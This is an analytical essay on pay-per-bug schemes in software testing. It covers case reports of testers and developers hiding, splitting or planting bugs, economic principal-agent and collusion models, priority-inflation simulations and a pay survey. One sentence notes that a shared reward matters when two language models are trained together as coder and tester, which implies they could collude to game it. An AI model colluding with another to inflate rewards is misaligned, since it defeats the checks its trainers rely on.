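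By then a tester who keeps finding bugs may upset people, so it is safer to rerun tests that the program has passed many times, or to write status reports and support manuals, which are useful to the company but don't uncover bugs. Developers and project managers also lower the count by closing loosely related reports as duplicates, rejecting more reports as user errors, and giving up on bugs that are hard to reproduce. Some have distracted testers by sending them on training courses or even to the movies.

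At some companies, testers and developers both despised the head-office staff who collected the metrics, and worked together to supply numbers that would make those staff go away. They slowed down testing before a milestone so that the project could officially reach it. They also told each other about bugs informally and entered them in the tracking system only when a fix was ready. At one of Kaner's client sites, staff wrote bugs on Post-It notes and stuck them to the inside wall of a cubicle. Each note stayed there until someone had fixed the bug or the numbers in the tracking system were low enough to add it. Kaner and Bond report that this worked fairly well, although notes sometimes fell off at night and the janitor swept them away.

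Hoffman saw similar pressure where managers relied on more elaborate formulas. If the formula predicted that a project had 200 bugs and that testing should find half of them, managers considered the product ready for release once testers had found 100. They took a higher count as a sign of a bad project and a lower one as a sign of a bad tester. Some testers received lower ratings, and therefore lower pay, for not finding bugs fast enough. Others held reports back, or padded the database with trivial ones, to keep their counts close to the prediction.

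Somebody once defended such a model to Hoffman by saying that an 18-month project had reported exactly the predicted number of bugs every week. He considered this statistically impossible, and simple arithmetic supports him. If discoveries were random and averaged ten a week, a given week would produce exactly ten about one time in eight. Two such weeks in a row would happen about one time in 64, and the project would have needed about 78. An outsider could detect this kind of manipulation from the counts alone, but only because the staff had made them match the predictions exactly.

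Kaner and Bond contrast this with test managers who respond to a drop in the count by trying new techniques, looking at neglected parts of the program and bringing in people with other skills. Eventually they run out of good ideas and the count falls anyway. That fall is better evidence that the program has improved, because the testers have been trying to prevent it.

### Rewards, penalties and several rates at once

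The programmer Joel Spolsky argued in Joel on Software's *Measurement* (2002) that neither rewarding bug fixes nor penalising bugs works. If developers are rewarded for fixing lots of bugs, he wrote, the best way to get ahead is to write careless code and then repair it. If they are penalised for creating bugs, they will hide them, or not tell the testers about new code in the hope that the testers will find fewer bugs.

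Spolsky's argument draws on Austin's book and depends on the claim that managers cannot supervise everything. He gives no case of his own involving bugs. His examples come from telephone support, where the computer maker Gateway withheld the monthly bonus from staff who spent more than 13 minutes with a customer. Workers began hanging up, pretending the line was faulty, and sometimes sending out new parts or whole computers to end the call. This shows how people can respond to a crude target, but developers do different work, and many would dislike writing bad code on purpose.

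The part about penalties has a little direct support. The commenter on The Daily WTF whose bonus depended on having few bugs in code sent for testing pointed out that his team could meet the target by sending no code. A team that finished early would have a financial reason to wait, since early delivery gave testers more time to find bugs. He thought the scheme had made things worse but didn't say how often anyone delayed.

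A team at Microsoft took another approach and watched several numbers at once. In 2004 Eric Lippert, a Microsoft developer, described how teams worked towards a "zero bug bounce". This is the first moment when every bug in the database is less than 48 hours old, can be postponed, or can't be fixed yet, for example because the developer is waiting for someone else's fix. Reaching it suggests that developers are fixing bugs faster than testers are finding them.

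Lippert knew that a team could fake this by postponing bugs too readily or wrongly closing them as "by design" or "not reproducible". It could also distract the testers, and his former manager used to joke that everyone should "go dangle shiny objects" outside their offices. So the team also tracked the postponement rate and the percentage of bugs that developers resolved as "by design". If either rose sharply as the target date approached, there might be a problem.

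This check is sensible and would probably have exposed the bulk closures Hoffman saw, if someone was tracking the right label. A rise in postponed bugs doesn't prove cheating, because a team near its release date may have good reasons to postpone more. The method also can't detect a bug that never enters the database. Bugs kept as notes on a cubicle wall don't affect the rates either, although a manager might wonder why so many bugs were fixed on the day they were reported. Lippert doesn't say whether his team ever caught anyone.

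Lippert's own experience shows why an honest developer can look bad on such measures. When his team fell behind, its half-dozen developers cancelled their meetings, moved into a classroom and did nothing but fix bugs for a week. Most of them fixed their bugs faster than expected. Lippert had four, all in a feature with an unclear specification, and found about six more while reading the code. He spent the week working out what the feature should do and rewriting it. Under the limit of five set by Hoffman's manager, he would have had a reason not to report the extra bugs.

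### The Defect Black Market

When a firm pays for bug fixes, people can also earn more by creating bugs. Alex Papadimoulis, the publisher of The Daily WTF, wrote the best-known account, "The Defect Black Market", for Visual Studio Magazine. He tells it as the experience of Damon, a developer at a warehousing and transportation company in Northern California.

During an overhaul of a company's logistics software, the chief technology officer paid testers and developers $10 each per bug, hoping to improve the code. On the first day they each made an extra $30 to $40, for three or four bugs. On the second day testers double-checked every test, developers worked through lunch, and the average rose to $50. Everyone worked harder still on the third day. By the fourth, the genuine bugs were running out. Testers repeated the same tests to find a handful of bugs, while developers kept reloading the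 list of unassigned bugs and took whatever appeared.

At lunch that day, a developer went out with a tester instead of his usual teammates. Another pair followed, and within minutes almost all the developers had paired up with testers. In the afternoon the developers turned to new features and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). As soon as they delivered the new code, testers found minor, obscure bugs that a developer could easily overlook, and the developers fixed them just as quickly. Average earnings for the day were $120, or twelve bugs each. The testers and developers were colluding to raise their joint reward at the employer's expense.

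Damon stayed out of it at first, but by the sixth day he was tired of watching colleagues get away with cheating and brag about it. A tester showed him what he could earn from bugs in a new communications module. If Damon left the check on the sender's address incomplete, perhaps by writing "Or" instead of "And", eight tests would fail. If he also used the original address instead of the validated one, another six would fail. The company would count each failure as a bug, so two small mistakes would bring each of them $140.

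Damon wrote the code but hesitated when he came to the "And" and went for a walk around the office. A colleague told him that the officer was already writing the announcement ending the bonuses.

The $140 depended on counting each of the 14 failures as a separate bug. Under WebKit's rule, which treats reports with the same cause as duplicates, they would have counted as two bugs, and the tester and developer would have earned $20 each. That would still have been easier money than an honest search on the fourth day, because the tester knew where to look and the developer knew what to change.

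Several readers thought the company had done rather well. One commenter on The Daily WTF guessed that it had got its repairs at a tenth of the usual time and cost, even allowing for some undeserved bonuses. The first three days fit that view, and a bonus that ended on the third evening might have been a bargain. But the officer would have had to know when the genuine bugs were about to run out, and the bug count didn't show this, because it was still rising on the fourth day.

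In 1998, blair answered a colleague's story about bug bonuses with a *Dilbert* strip. The colleague had heard from a former client that a medium-sized consulting firm introduced a year-end bonus that depended partly on documenting and fixing bugs in its own programs. The bug count rose roughly tenfold the following year. The colleague's tone suggests that people were creating bugs, but staff who had previously fixed small faults without recording them would also have started to write them down. A manager looking only at the count couldn't tell how much of the increase came from each.

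### When the developer pays

In his experiment at Microsoft, Raymond Chen paid the testers himself, so planting a bug would have cost him money. Unlike Damon and his partner, he and the tester could not both profit from a planted bug.

Chen reports no abuse, though he doesn't say outright that there was none. Nor does he say whether he ever closed a report to save money, only that he likes to think he decided on the technical merits. He was recalling events from more than a decade earlier. The testers might remember it differently, since some may have felt awkward about disputing a colleague's decision when he was paying them himself.

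Chen had also volunteered for the arrangement, which would be harder to impose. A commenter on The Daily WTF proposed making programmers pay testers $10 for each bug, and testers pay the company $100 for each one that reached customers. Others replied that the staff would quit. One suggested taking the money out of a fixed bonus so that nobody would lose salary, which is easier to accept but turns the scheme back into a penalty for reported bugs. Another reader joked that under penalties, testers would offer to record bugs in a "secret defect database" for a small fee. Hoffman's testers had already done something similar without charging.

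### How far to trust the stories

Hoffman based his examples on real companies but changed details so that readers couldn't identify them, and he sometimes combined observations from several organisations. The escalating series of rules may therefore never have happened at one firm in that order. The 25 duplicates appear twice in his paper, once as a separate example and once as a step in the series, so a reader could mistake one event for two. Hoffman says people often recognise their own workplaces in his cases, which is some evidence that the behaviour is common, though people can also recognise themselves in vague descriptions.

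The black market story is weaker evidence. Visual Studio Magazine offered readers $100 and a T-shirt for each story it printed, which rewarded a good story whether or not it was true. The dates are also inconsistent. The market supposedly lasted five days in total, and Damon changes his mind on the sixth day. By then it had lasted about three days if it opened at lunch on the fourth day, or at least six if the count starts with the bonuses. The ending is also very convenient, since the scheme collapses just as the hero is about to give in.

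Readers of The Daily WTF were suspicious of the story. One had heard it from several people, each of whom claimed it had happened to them. Another had heard variations for at least 20 years and wondered whether it had ever really happened. Some of this familiarity has an innocent explanation, since the column had appeared in print earlier and one reader remembered it from there. But the plot was clearly in circulation before Damon's version, and a storyteller could have borrowed it.

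People are also more likely to retell failures, since a bug bonus that works without incident makes a poor anecdote. The philosopher Michael Levin made a similar point about the cartoonist Scott Adams in *Dilbert's Mistake* (The Free Market, 1997), which is mainly a defence of business. Levin argued that Adams took many of his ideas from emails by disgruntled workers, while the millions who were content with their jobs had no reason to write to him.

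In *Clearing your bug log*, Levine (2008) repeats a business partner's account of a company that paid staff $50, $75 or $100, depending on severity, for each known bug they fixed over their holiday break. Testers had to approve every fix, and the person who fixed the most bugs got a bonus of about $500. The staff fixed about 100 bugs, which would have cost the company between $5,000 and $10,000 plus the bonus, and management was thinking of doing it again.

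Some of the success probably came from the design. The company paid only for bugs already on its list, so nobody could earn anything by planting a new one, and the break was too short for people to learn many tricks. Repeating the offer could give developers a reason to leave bugs unfixed until the next one. The account is only a paragraph long, comes second-hand from someone with a connection to the company, and doesn't cover whether the repairs lasted.

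The case reports can show that particular kinds of behaviour are possible, but not how often bug-count incentives go wrong or how much damage they do on average. They are more convincing when people independently describe the same behaviour, but these accounts are less independent than they look. Hoffman and Kaner attended the same workshop on measurement in December 1999, and Kaner and Bond took some of their examples from Hoffman, though they add that Kaner had seen most of the effects himself at client sites. Spolsky and Chen Ping both credit Austin's book. Lippert and Raymond Chen worked for the same company.

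Even so, the evidence for hiding and relabelling is fairly good. Chen Ping confessed to it and had no obvious reason to invent the story. Lippert's team considered false resolutions likely enough to track them. Kaner's Post-It notes and Hoffman's pocket lists are different ways of doing the same thing, and the detail about the janitor sounds like something someone saw. The evidence for planting is much weaker. It consists of a suspiciously tidy magazine story, an ambiguous increase at a consulting firm, and a comic strip. Damon never got round to planting a bug, and none of these accounts comes from a developer who admits to having done so.

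## Economic models of pay per bug

Economists try to predict which pay scheme will lead to which trick by writing down what each person gains from each action and calculating which action gains them the most. The predictions are only as reliable as the assumptions behind them. For bug bonuses, the most important assumption is how much good work testers would do without being paid per bug.

### Easy bugs and deep bugs

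Suppose a program has two kinds of bug. An easy bug takes a tester one hour to find and is worth $50 to the firm. A deep bug takes ten hours and is worth $5,000. The firm pays $10 for either kind. In a 40-hour week, a tester can find 40 easy bugs, earning $400 and producing $2,000 of value, or four deep bugs, earning $40 and producing $20,000 of value.

The firm could try to correct this by paying $100 for a deep bug, so that testers averaged $10 an hour either way, but income from deep bugs would vary more. If they turn up at random, at an average of four a week, the weekly bonus will typically be about $200 above or below its $400 average. For easy bugs the typical swing is only about $63, so a tester who wants a steady income will still choose them. The firm would have to pay more than $100 for a deep bug, and somebody would have to decide which bugs were deep. That person would face the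 same problems with severity labels that Osterman's colleagues discussed over lunch.

Holmstrom and Milgrom worked out the general problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). They asked why many employees earn a fixed wage even where the firm has a good measure of output, when earlier theory implied that firms should tie pay to output much more often than they do. Their answer was that most jobs have several parts, and that a bonus for one part also affects how much attention the worker gives to the others.

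In the simplest version, a worker has two tasks. The firm can measure the first, with some error, but can't measure the second at all. It pays a fixed wage plus a bonus, α₁, for each unit of measured output. The worker puts more effort into each task until a little more would cost more in fatigue than it brought in, and the firm chooses the bonus knowing this. If the worker does some of both tasks, the best bonus is:

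α₁ = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂) ÷ [1 + r × σ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂² / C₂₂)]

- B₁ and B₂ are the values to the firm of a little more effort on the measured task and on the unmeasured one.
- C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the rates at which each task becomes more tiring as the worker does more of it.
- C₁₂ is the rate at which the second task becomes more tiring as the worker does more of the first. It is positive when the tasks compete for the same time and energy.
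- r is the strength of the worker's dislike of risk.
- σ² is the variance of the measurement error, which is large when luck has a big effect on measured output.

The first bracket is the firm's net gain from another unit of measured effort. The firm gets B₁, but the worker also takes C₁₂/C₂₂ of a unit away from the second task, where each unit is worth B₂. The second bracket reduces the bonus when the measure depends on luck, because a worker who dislikes risk wants higher average pay to accept an uncertain income.

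Competition between tasks can greatly reduce the best bonus. Suppose another hour of measured work is worth $50, another hour of unmeasured work is worth $80, and C₁₁, C₂₂ and r × σ² all equal 1. If the tasks don't compete, C₁₂ is zero and the best bonus is 50 ÷ 2, or $25. If C₁₂ is 0.5, the best bonus is 10 ÷ 1.75, or about $5.70. The value of the measured work and the accuracy of the measure are unchanged, so the whole reduction comes from the work that the bonus would lead people to neglect. If the unmeasured hour were worth $100, the best bonus would be zero. Above $100 it would be negative, meaning the firm should charge workers for measured output.

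The case for bug bonuses is stronger if the two tasks help each other. Finding easy bugs may teach a tester enough about the program to find deep ones faster, in which case C₁₂ is negative and the formula gives a larger bonus than it would for unrelated tasks. This is more plausible for a tester who is new to a product than for one who is reporting poor handling of bad input for the hundredth time.

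Often the tasks compete for the same hours, and an hour on either is equally tiring. Any bonus for the first task then draws all the effort away from the second. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a contractor who remodels a house. The owner can check whether the contractor finishes on time, but not whether the contractor was courteous and attentive to detail. If the job is worthless without that attention, the best contract is a fixed fee with no reward for punctuality. This holds even if the contractor doesn't mind risk, so noise in the measure isn't the cause.

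The same paper suggests giving tasks that are easy to measure to one worker, with strong incentives, and tasks that are hard to measure to another, with weak ones. A test manager could pay a bonus to people who run routine checks and a salary to people who look for bugs serious enough to block a release. But according to the paper, some tasks can't be separated, because a worker can always trade care for speed. A tester on the routine checks could still save time by writing worse reports.

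The evidence supporting the model comes from outside software. Piece rates are relatively rare in manufacturing, and firms that use them often monitor quality carefully. In the electronics industry, difficulty in measuring each salesperson's sales was the best predictor that a firm would employ its own sales staff instead of independent representatives. These facts about which contracts firms choose fit the model, but they don't show how much damage a badly chosen contract does.

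### Testers who would otherwise do nothing

The argument for a fixed wage assumes that people enjoy working up to a point and, within that limit, are willing to divide their time as the firm prefers. Rasmusen's textbook chapter *Further Topics in Moral Hazard* (2005) compares the outcomes of two games, one with this kind of assumption and one without it.

In the first game, the worker must spend the whole day on two tasks, and the firm can see only the output of the first. On a flat wage, the worker splits the day equally, because effort on either task becomes more unpleasant the more of it the worker does. If the firm wants more than half the day spent on the hidden task, a bonus for the visible one draws effort away from it, and a contract that ties pay proportionally to output would have to fine the worker for visible output.

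The firm could instead set an exact target for visible output and pay the worker only for hitting it exactly. This works in the game because the worker can change the output only by working. But Hoffman's testers, whose managers held them to a predicted bug count, could also hit the number by withholding reports or adding trivial ones.

In a footnote, Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for this kind of manipulation. If it wastes resources, the firm should set the bonus by weighing the waste against the extra real work the bonus produces. The same applies to defect splitting. A firm might reasonably accept some extra reports about misaligned text if the bonus also made people test harder, but the more easily testers can split defects, the smaller the bonus should be.

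In the second game, the worker can also loaf, so a flat wage now produces no effort on either task. A bonus for the visible task can't reduce effort on the hidden one, since the worker would not have done it anyway. The firm may do best to ignore the hidden task and set the right bonus for the visible one.

The firm's other option is to monitor the worker. In Rasmusen's version, the firm checks at a random moment what the worker is doing and pays a different amount for each task. This can produce any division of effort the firm wants, but the monitoring may cost more than it is worth. Kaner's weekly visits to testers' desks were similar but were not tied to pay.

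### Distortion and dysfunction

Austin made unpaid effort central to his model. He added a customer to the usual pair of firm and worker. The customer's preferences determine what each kind of effort is worth, so any total amount of effort has a best mix. The worker has some internal motivation, a wish to do the job well regardless of pay.

The model has three levels of supervision. Without supervision, the worker makes a limited effort but divides it among the dimensions of the job as the customer prefers. Under full supervision, the firm measures every critical dimension, so it can demand more effort, divided in the same way. Under partial supervision, the firm measures only some of those dimensions, and the worker shifts effort towards them.

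Austin calls this shift distortion. It becomes dysfunction when it is so strong that the firm would do better without the measure. For example, the sociologist Peter Blau studied an employment agency that judged its staff by how many interviews they held with job seekers. Some extra interviews might have been useful even if staff neglected other work a little, but if staff stopped contacting employers altogether, the interviews wouldn't find anyone a job.

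The $10 bug bonus can have either effect, depending on the tester. With the bonus, the tester spends the whole week on easy bugs, and the firm keeps $1,600 of value after paying $400 in bonuses. If the tester would otherwise have found ten easy bugs and spent the rest of the week reading the news, the firm would have had $500 without the bonus, so it gains $1,100. The bonus still distorts the tester's effort, since the same hours spent on deep bugs would have been worth ten times as much.

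Suppose that without the bonus, the tester would have divided the week evenly between easy and deep bugs. That would have produced 20 easy bugs and two deep ones, worth $11,000. The firm gets $1,600 with the bonus, so the bonus costs it $9,400. The bonus does harm even if the tester has very little internal motivation. A tester on salary alone who found only one deep bug every three weeks would be worth about $1,670 a week, slightly more than the firm gets with the bonus.

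The manager can't use the bug count to tell these cases apart. The count rises to 40 in both, from 10 in the first and from 22 in the second. DeMarco and Lister's foreword describes dysfunction as a comforting rise in the measure while performance toward the goal gets worse.

Austin offers two explanations for why firms don't notice. The earnest one is that managers mistake partial supervision for full supervision, and a rising count seems to confirm that they are measuring everything that matters. The cynical one is that managers benefit from showing their own superiors a good number, so they have little reason to question it. Hoffman's cases could support either explanation. The managers who kept inventing rules against hidden bugs seem earnest, but a manager who wanted to declare a product ready might prefer not to ask where the bugs had gone.

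Full supervision would avoid the problem, but it is expensive and sometimes impossible. For a tester, it would have to cover bugs, coaching, the clarity of reports and the willingness to deliver bad news. Where measurement is this difficult, Austin prefers to delegate the work and build internal motivation. He also warns that external rewards can weaken the motivation workers already have.

### Measuring only for information

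Austin distinguishes motivational measurement, which is meant to change what people do, from informational measurement, which is meant to tell managers what is happening. He doesn't conclude that firms should stop measuring. A firm could use bug counts for information, to find out which stage of development produces the most faults or to decide where to send more testers. These uses don't require tying bonuses to the counts, and the information is best when counting doesn't change how people behave.

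The same number can be used both to inform decisions and to appraise employees. A figure showing that a project is late can help a manager decide whether to add staff, but also whose raise to cut. Employees know this, and Austin argues that they won't believe a promise to use the data only for information unless they trust their managers more than people in most organisations do. Otherwise they will prepare for an appraisal, making the data less reliable.

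He illustrates this by altering a popular comparison between a manager and a pilot. In his version, gremlins operate the plane's controls and set the cockpit dials, and each gremlin worries that the pilot might replace it. The plane could fly into a mountain while the dials showed steady progress. Chen Ping's colleagues did much the same with their defect count, although they had no bonus at stake.

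The firm could make the promise more believable by collecting totals for groups, so that nobody can trace a figure to one person. It could also leave the data with the workers so they can assess themselves, as a programmer does with a private log of mistakes. Group totals don't protect the group itself, and several people in Hoffman's cases hid bugs to improve the figures for a whole project.

Even if everybody believes the promise, the firm still has to divide the money for raises, and without a count it has to rely on managers' impressions. Austin's approach replaces the problems of counting with the problems of managers' judgment, which may be an improvement if the manager knows the work as well as Kaner did.

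A deeper objection concerns trust. Rasmusen quotes the ancient Chinese thinker Han Fei Tzu, who complained that hardly ten honest men could be found to fill hundreds of government offices. He concluded that a ruler should rely on firm rules instead of searching for good people. Economists have generally agreed with him. Rasmusen thinks the point still holds, but adds that honest people do exist and that the simpler contracts suitable for them have advantages.

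Neither model can settle the matter, because each assumes what work people will do without being paid specifically for it. The tester who filed four showstoppers a month in Kaner's group clearly didn't need a bonus to look for deep bugs, but it would take data to find out how many testers are like him.

### Deals between a tester and a developer

In the models so far, each worker acts alone. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, examined what happens when an inspector and the person they inspect can make a deal.

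In his example, a worker makes pieces, some of them faulty, and the employer can see only how many the worker delivers. An inspector examines a sample and reports how many are faulty. If no one can make secret payments, an inspector on a fixed salary has no reason to lie, so the employer can rely on the reports and reduce the worker's pay for each reported fault.

This arrangement fails if the worker can secretly pay the inspector. Each fault the inspector leaves out saves the worker money, and the two can share the saving. In this extreme case, the employer learns nothing from the reports and has no reason to hire an inspector.

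The payment need not be cash, which would be easy to spot. Tirole mentions workers who cause their foreman less trouble, defence contractors who later hire the officials they dealt with, and affection and respect. Hoffman's testers, who withheld reports to befriend developers under pressure, fit this pattern. Tirole also expects deals to be easier in long relationships, since each side can return favours later. An employer can therefore rotate inspectors or bring in outsiders, but outsiders are expensive and often have less access to information.

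An inspector can also accept payment in advance for not looking. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) extend Tirole's approach to this case in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*. For a tester, this would mean agreeing to leave a module alone, which would be harder to detect than a suppressed report because there would be no known bug on anyone's private list. Bac and Kucuksenel show that the employer can ignore this danger when inspection is likely to produce information cheaply.

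The following rule applies Tirole's reasoning to software, which his paper doesn't discuss. Suppose the tester receives b dollars for each recorded bug and the developer receives s dollars, where s is negative if the developer pays a penalty. Each recorded bug then changes their joint income by b + s. Leaving aside effort and the risk of getting caught, the pair gains by inventing bugs if b + s is positive and by hiding them if it is negative. If it is zero, neither action brings in any money for them to share.

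| Scheme | b | s | b + s | What the pair gains from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 to each | $10 | $10 | $20 | Inventing bugs |
| $10 penalty for the developer alone | $0 | −$10 | −$10 | Hiding bugs |
| Developer pays the tester $10 | $10 | −$10 | $0 | Neither |

When a tester and a developer each get $10 per bug, an invented bug earns the pair $20. The firm pays each of them directly, so neither has to secretly pay the other. The story of the Defect Black Market describes this scheme.

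If only the developer is penalised, at $10 per bug, each unreported bug saves the developer $10. The developer would pay up to that amount for the tester's silence, and the tester, who earns nothing from reporting, loses no money by agreeing, so a small favour could be enough. If the firm also pays the tester for each bug, the two may still collude when the tester's reward is smaller than the developer's penalty. For example, if the tester earns $10 for a bug that costs the developer $25, any side payment between those amounts leaves both better off than an honest report.

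When the developer pays the tester, as in Chen's experiment, inventing or hiding a bug only shifts $10 between them, so the pair gains nothing by colluding. But every report becomes a dispute over money, and the firm needs someone to settle these disputes. A tester acting alone can still gain by splitting a bug in two, and the developer can gain by rejecting a valid report.

A Daily WTF commenter remembered a scheme in which the combined payment was also fixed, so every dollar paid to testers came out of the developers' share. Tirole thinks this is one reason that organisations often let supervisors divide a fixed reward but not change its size. He notes that a supervisor can still show favouritism by colluding with some of the workers against the others. The combined reward also matters when researchers train two language models together, one to write code and one to test it.

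The rule is more realistic when it includes the risk of getting caught. Suppose a tester and a developer would lose $50,000 between them if the firm fired them for planting a bug. A one-in-a-thousand chance of being fired would then cost them $50 on average, much more than the $20 they would earn. Hiding a bug is safer, because a tester who files no report can claim not to have noticed it. This may be why there is much better evidence of hidden bugs than of planted ones.

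Another commenter proposed making it more expensive to hide bugs by charging testers $100 for each one that reached a customer. With a $10 penalty for the developer, it would be unprofitable for the pair to hide any bug that had more than a 10% chance of reaching a customer. The firm would have to work out which tester should have caught the bug.

The sum of gains and losses from a recorded bug should also include everyone who can influence the record. If a tester's and a developer's payments cancel out, but both would please their manager by shipping on time, each recorded bug leaves all three worse off. They then share a reason to keep it out of the database, as the people with Post-It notes on a cubicle wall did.

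### Exaggerated priorities in *The Assessor's Dilemma*

People can also gain from a bug report by exaggerating its urgency. In O'Reilly's *Priority Inflation*, a programmer recalls a team that graded bugs from 1, for trivial ones, to 4, for emergencies. There were so many bugs that only those graded 4 were sure to get attention, and people soon realised there was little point in reporting a bug at any lower grade. Getting a bug fixed was enough incentive to inflate its priority, even without a bonus.

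Gavidia-Calderon, Sarro and colleagues (2020), in *The Assessor's Dilemma*, used a survey of 152 software engineers and a simulated game to study inflated bug priorities. About 25% of the engineers worked on projects where inflated priorities were frequent, and another 64% on projects where they were occasional. Fifteen percent said understated priorities were frequent, and 65% said they were occasional. About 31% thought wrong priorities significantly affected their daily work, while half thought the effect was minimal.

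The researchers recruited whoever they could reach, so the percentages may not hold for engineers in general. Respondents also had to judge whether other people's labels were wrong, and a tester and a developer may honestly disagree about what is urgent. The high figures for understatement suggest some mislabelling was accidental, since a reporter who wants a bug fixed has no obvious reason to play it down.

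For the game, the researchers extracted labelling strategies from 42,620 entries in the tracking database of Apache, a large family of open-source projects. The players are people who report bugs, and each chooses a strategy, such as labelling honestly or dishonestly. The payoff depends on how many of the player's bugs developers fix and on the priorities the player gave them. There are too many possible combinations to solve with equations alone, so the researchers simulated the bug-fixing process to estimate the payoffs. They then looked for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only their own.

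The first simulation modeled the common arrangement in which the reporter sets the priority and a developer does the repair. In the only equilibrium it produced, everyone was dishonest. If others exaggerate their bugs' priority, an honest reporter's bugs go to the back of the queue.

Many firms have a separate team review priority labels to catch wrong ones. In simulations, everyone was still dishonest whether the reviewers caught half of the wrong labels or 90% of them. The reviews also slowed development.

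The 90% review failed because it didn't penalize reporters for false labels. Let d be the chance that reviewers catch a false label, g the reporter's gain if they miss it, and L the reporter's loss if they catch it. On average, a reporter gains by lying when (1 − d) × g is greater than d × L. Under ordinary review, the team only corrects the label, so L is zero. A false label then has a 10% chance of moving the bug up the queue, and otherwise the bug ends up where an honest label would have put it. Even a 99% review would leave a reason to lie. With perfect reviewers, lying and honesty have the same result, so the simulation produced several equilibria in that case.

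Gavidia-Calderon and colleagues proposed a different process called assessor-throttling. The reporter still sets the bug's priority, and nobody reviews it before the repair. After fixing the bug, the developer also assigns it a priority. If the two priorities differ, the reporter loses some reputation. How soon the reporter's later bugs get fixed depends on both that reputation and the bugs' priorities.

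With a penalty of 20% or 22%, the only equilibrium was for everyone to be honest. The penalty deters false labels by delaying the reporter's other bugs, and it can be small if detection is reliable. When the chance of detection is 90%, the loss from being caught only has to exceed one-ninth of the gain from going undetected. Developers assess each report as they fix the bug, so no report has to wait for a reviewer. In the simulation, the process resolved 97% of high-priority tasks, which was 69% better than relying on reporters' own labels.

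The researchers also built TheFed, a browser extension that lets teams use the process with the tracking system JIRA. But the 97% and the return to honesty are both simulation results, and they depend on reporters who care about getting their own bugs fixed, respond to the payoffs and choose from a limited list of strategies. A real reporter might find a strategy outside that list, such as building up a good reputation on unimportant bugs and using it on one that matters.

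The simulation also assumes that a developer who has just fixed a bug has a fair idea of how urgent it was. The developer will know what was wrong in the code, but may know less about how many customers complained. Tian and colleagues found disagreement between severity labels. Severity isn't quite the same as priority, but similar disagreement over priority would cost honest reporters some of their reputation. They might then copy whatever label the developer usually preferred.

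Finally, the developer has to be impartial. In the game, developers gain nothing by lowering a bug's priority. If a firm penalised developers for urgent bugs in their code, they could call every bug minor after fixing it, and testers who had labelled the bugs correctly would lose their place in the queue. A tester could avoid this by agreeing on a lower priority with the developer beforehand, which would be another form of collusion.

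## Surveys and controlled experiments

There is little evidence on how many firms pay bug bonuses or whether people respond to them as economic models predict. Much of it comes from Bershadskyy, Krüger and colleagues (2025), who ran both a survey and an experiment for *A Laboratory Experiment on Using Different Financial-Incentivization Schemes in Software-Engineering Experimentation*.

### How common pay per bug is

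The researchers asked people in software firms which components made up their pay and which they would prefer. They received 39 responses, 30 of them usable. Respondents could choose more than one component.

| Pay component | Have it now | Would prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| Wage for hours worked | 24 | 16 |
| Fixed payment per task | 2 | 0 |
| Bonus for completing a task, such as finding all bugs | 0 | 3 |
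| Bonus for the quality of one's own work, such as each correctly identified bug | 0 | 12 |
| Bonus for working fast | 0 | 9 |
| Bonus linked to company performance | 12 | 16 |
| Penalty for low quality, such as missed bugs | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty for slow work | 0 | 0 |

Nobody reported receiving a personal bonus for each correctly identified bug, but 12 people preferred the category that included one. They may not all have wanted pay per bug, since the category was a bonus for quality and the bug bonus was only an example. Someone who wanted a reward for writing clean code would have chosen it too. The researchers also told developers and testers to answer as if they led the team or organisation, so the preferences are partly about how respondents would pay other people, though no respondent chose a penalty.

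The zero for personal bonuses may not be exact either. Nobody ticked any of the personal bonuses on the list, but Bershadskyy and colleagues include a fixed wage plus a bonus for one's own performance among the combinations people reported.

If one in ten employees earned a bonus per bug, a random sample of 30 would have only about a 4% chance of including none of them. But this sample was far from random, because the researchers recruited personal contacts, people they reached through social media, and eight employees of one German company. Twenty respondents worked in Germany, and the researchers excluded freelancers, who usually charge by the task.

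Only two of the 30 were testers, and most of the stories about bug bonuses are about testers. Even if half of all testers were paid by the bug, there would be a one in four chance that neither of two testers picked at random was paid that way.

The question was also only about pay components. Kaner and Bond described companies that used bug counts to decide raises and promotions, and a tester at one of those companies could truthfully have reported a fixed wage. The larger survey in *The Assessor's Dilemma* doesn't help here because it covered inflated priorities, not pay. Explicit pay per bug is therefore probably uncommon among salaried developers today, but these figures don't show how common it is among testers, or how common it was in the 1990s.

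### Programmers with different objectives

The best-known experiment on programmers' goals used objectives instead of bonuses. In *Goals and Performance in Computer Programming*, Weinberg and Schulman (1974) gave five teams the same programming task but told each to optimise something different. They then ranked every team on all five objectives, with 1 as the best rank.

| Team's objective | Programming time | Number of statements | Memory use | Clarity of code | Clarity of output |
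|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least programming time | **1** | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Fewest statements | 2–3 | **1** | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Least memory | 5 | 2 | **1** | 4 | 4 |
| Clearest code | 4 | 3 | 3 | **2** | 2 |
| Clearest output | 2–3 | 5 | 5 | 1 | **1** |

Four teams came first on their own objective, and the fifth came second. If the objectives had made no difference and the five rankings were unrelated, at least four teams would have come first on their own objective less than once in a hundred experiments. Each objective had only one team, so talent could explain any single team's result, but it is hard to see how it could explain the whole pattern.

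The teams did worse on other objectives. The team that finished fastest wrote the least clear code, and the team that used the least memory took the longest. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this shift of effort when tasks compete. Some objectives went together, though. The team told to produce clear output also wrote the clearest code, beating the team told to write clear code. An employer who rewards one quality may therefore get another without rewarding it, but would have to know which qualities go together.

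None of the objectives was to find or avoid bugs, and ranks don't show how large the differences were. The experiment is still relevant to bug counts because stating an objective seems to have been enough to change the work. A manager who announces that bug counts matter may get some of the same distortion without paying bonuses, as Chen Ping's story suggests.

In *The Impact of Goals on Software Project Management*, Abdel-Hamid, Sengupta and Swett (1999) point out that people may fail to reach a goal because they make errors or lack the necessary ability, especially in a task as complex as managing software development. The experiment by Bershadskyy and colleagues showed that the same is true of finding bugs.

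### Paying students to find planted bugs

The researchers knew of no earlier experiment on how pay affects code review (reading a program to look for faults). They set out their hypotheses and main tests before collecting the data, which made it harder to pick a favourable result afterwards.

The researchers recruited 67 people, mainly computer science students, at a university in Magdeburg, Germany. The participants had been programming for about four years on average. Each read a short Java program that sorted and searched a list. The researchers had planted three bugs in it by making small changes to correct code. They told participants that the program didn't work as expected, but not how many bugs it had. Participants ticked a box beside each line they thought was faulty and could submit their answers whenever they liked.

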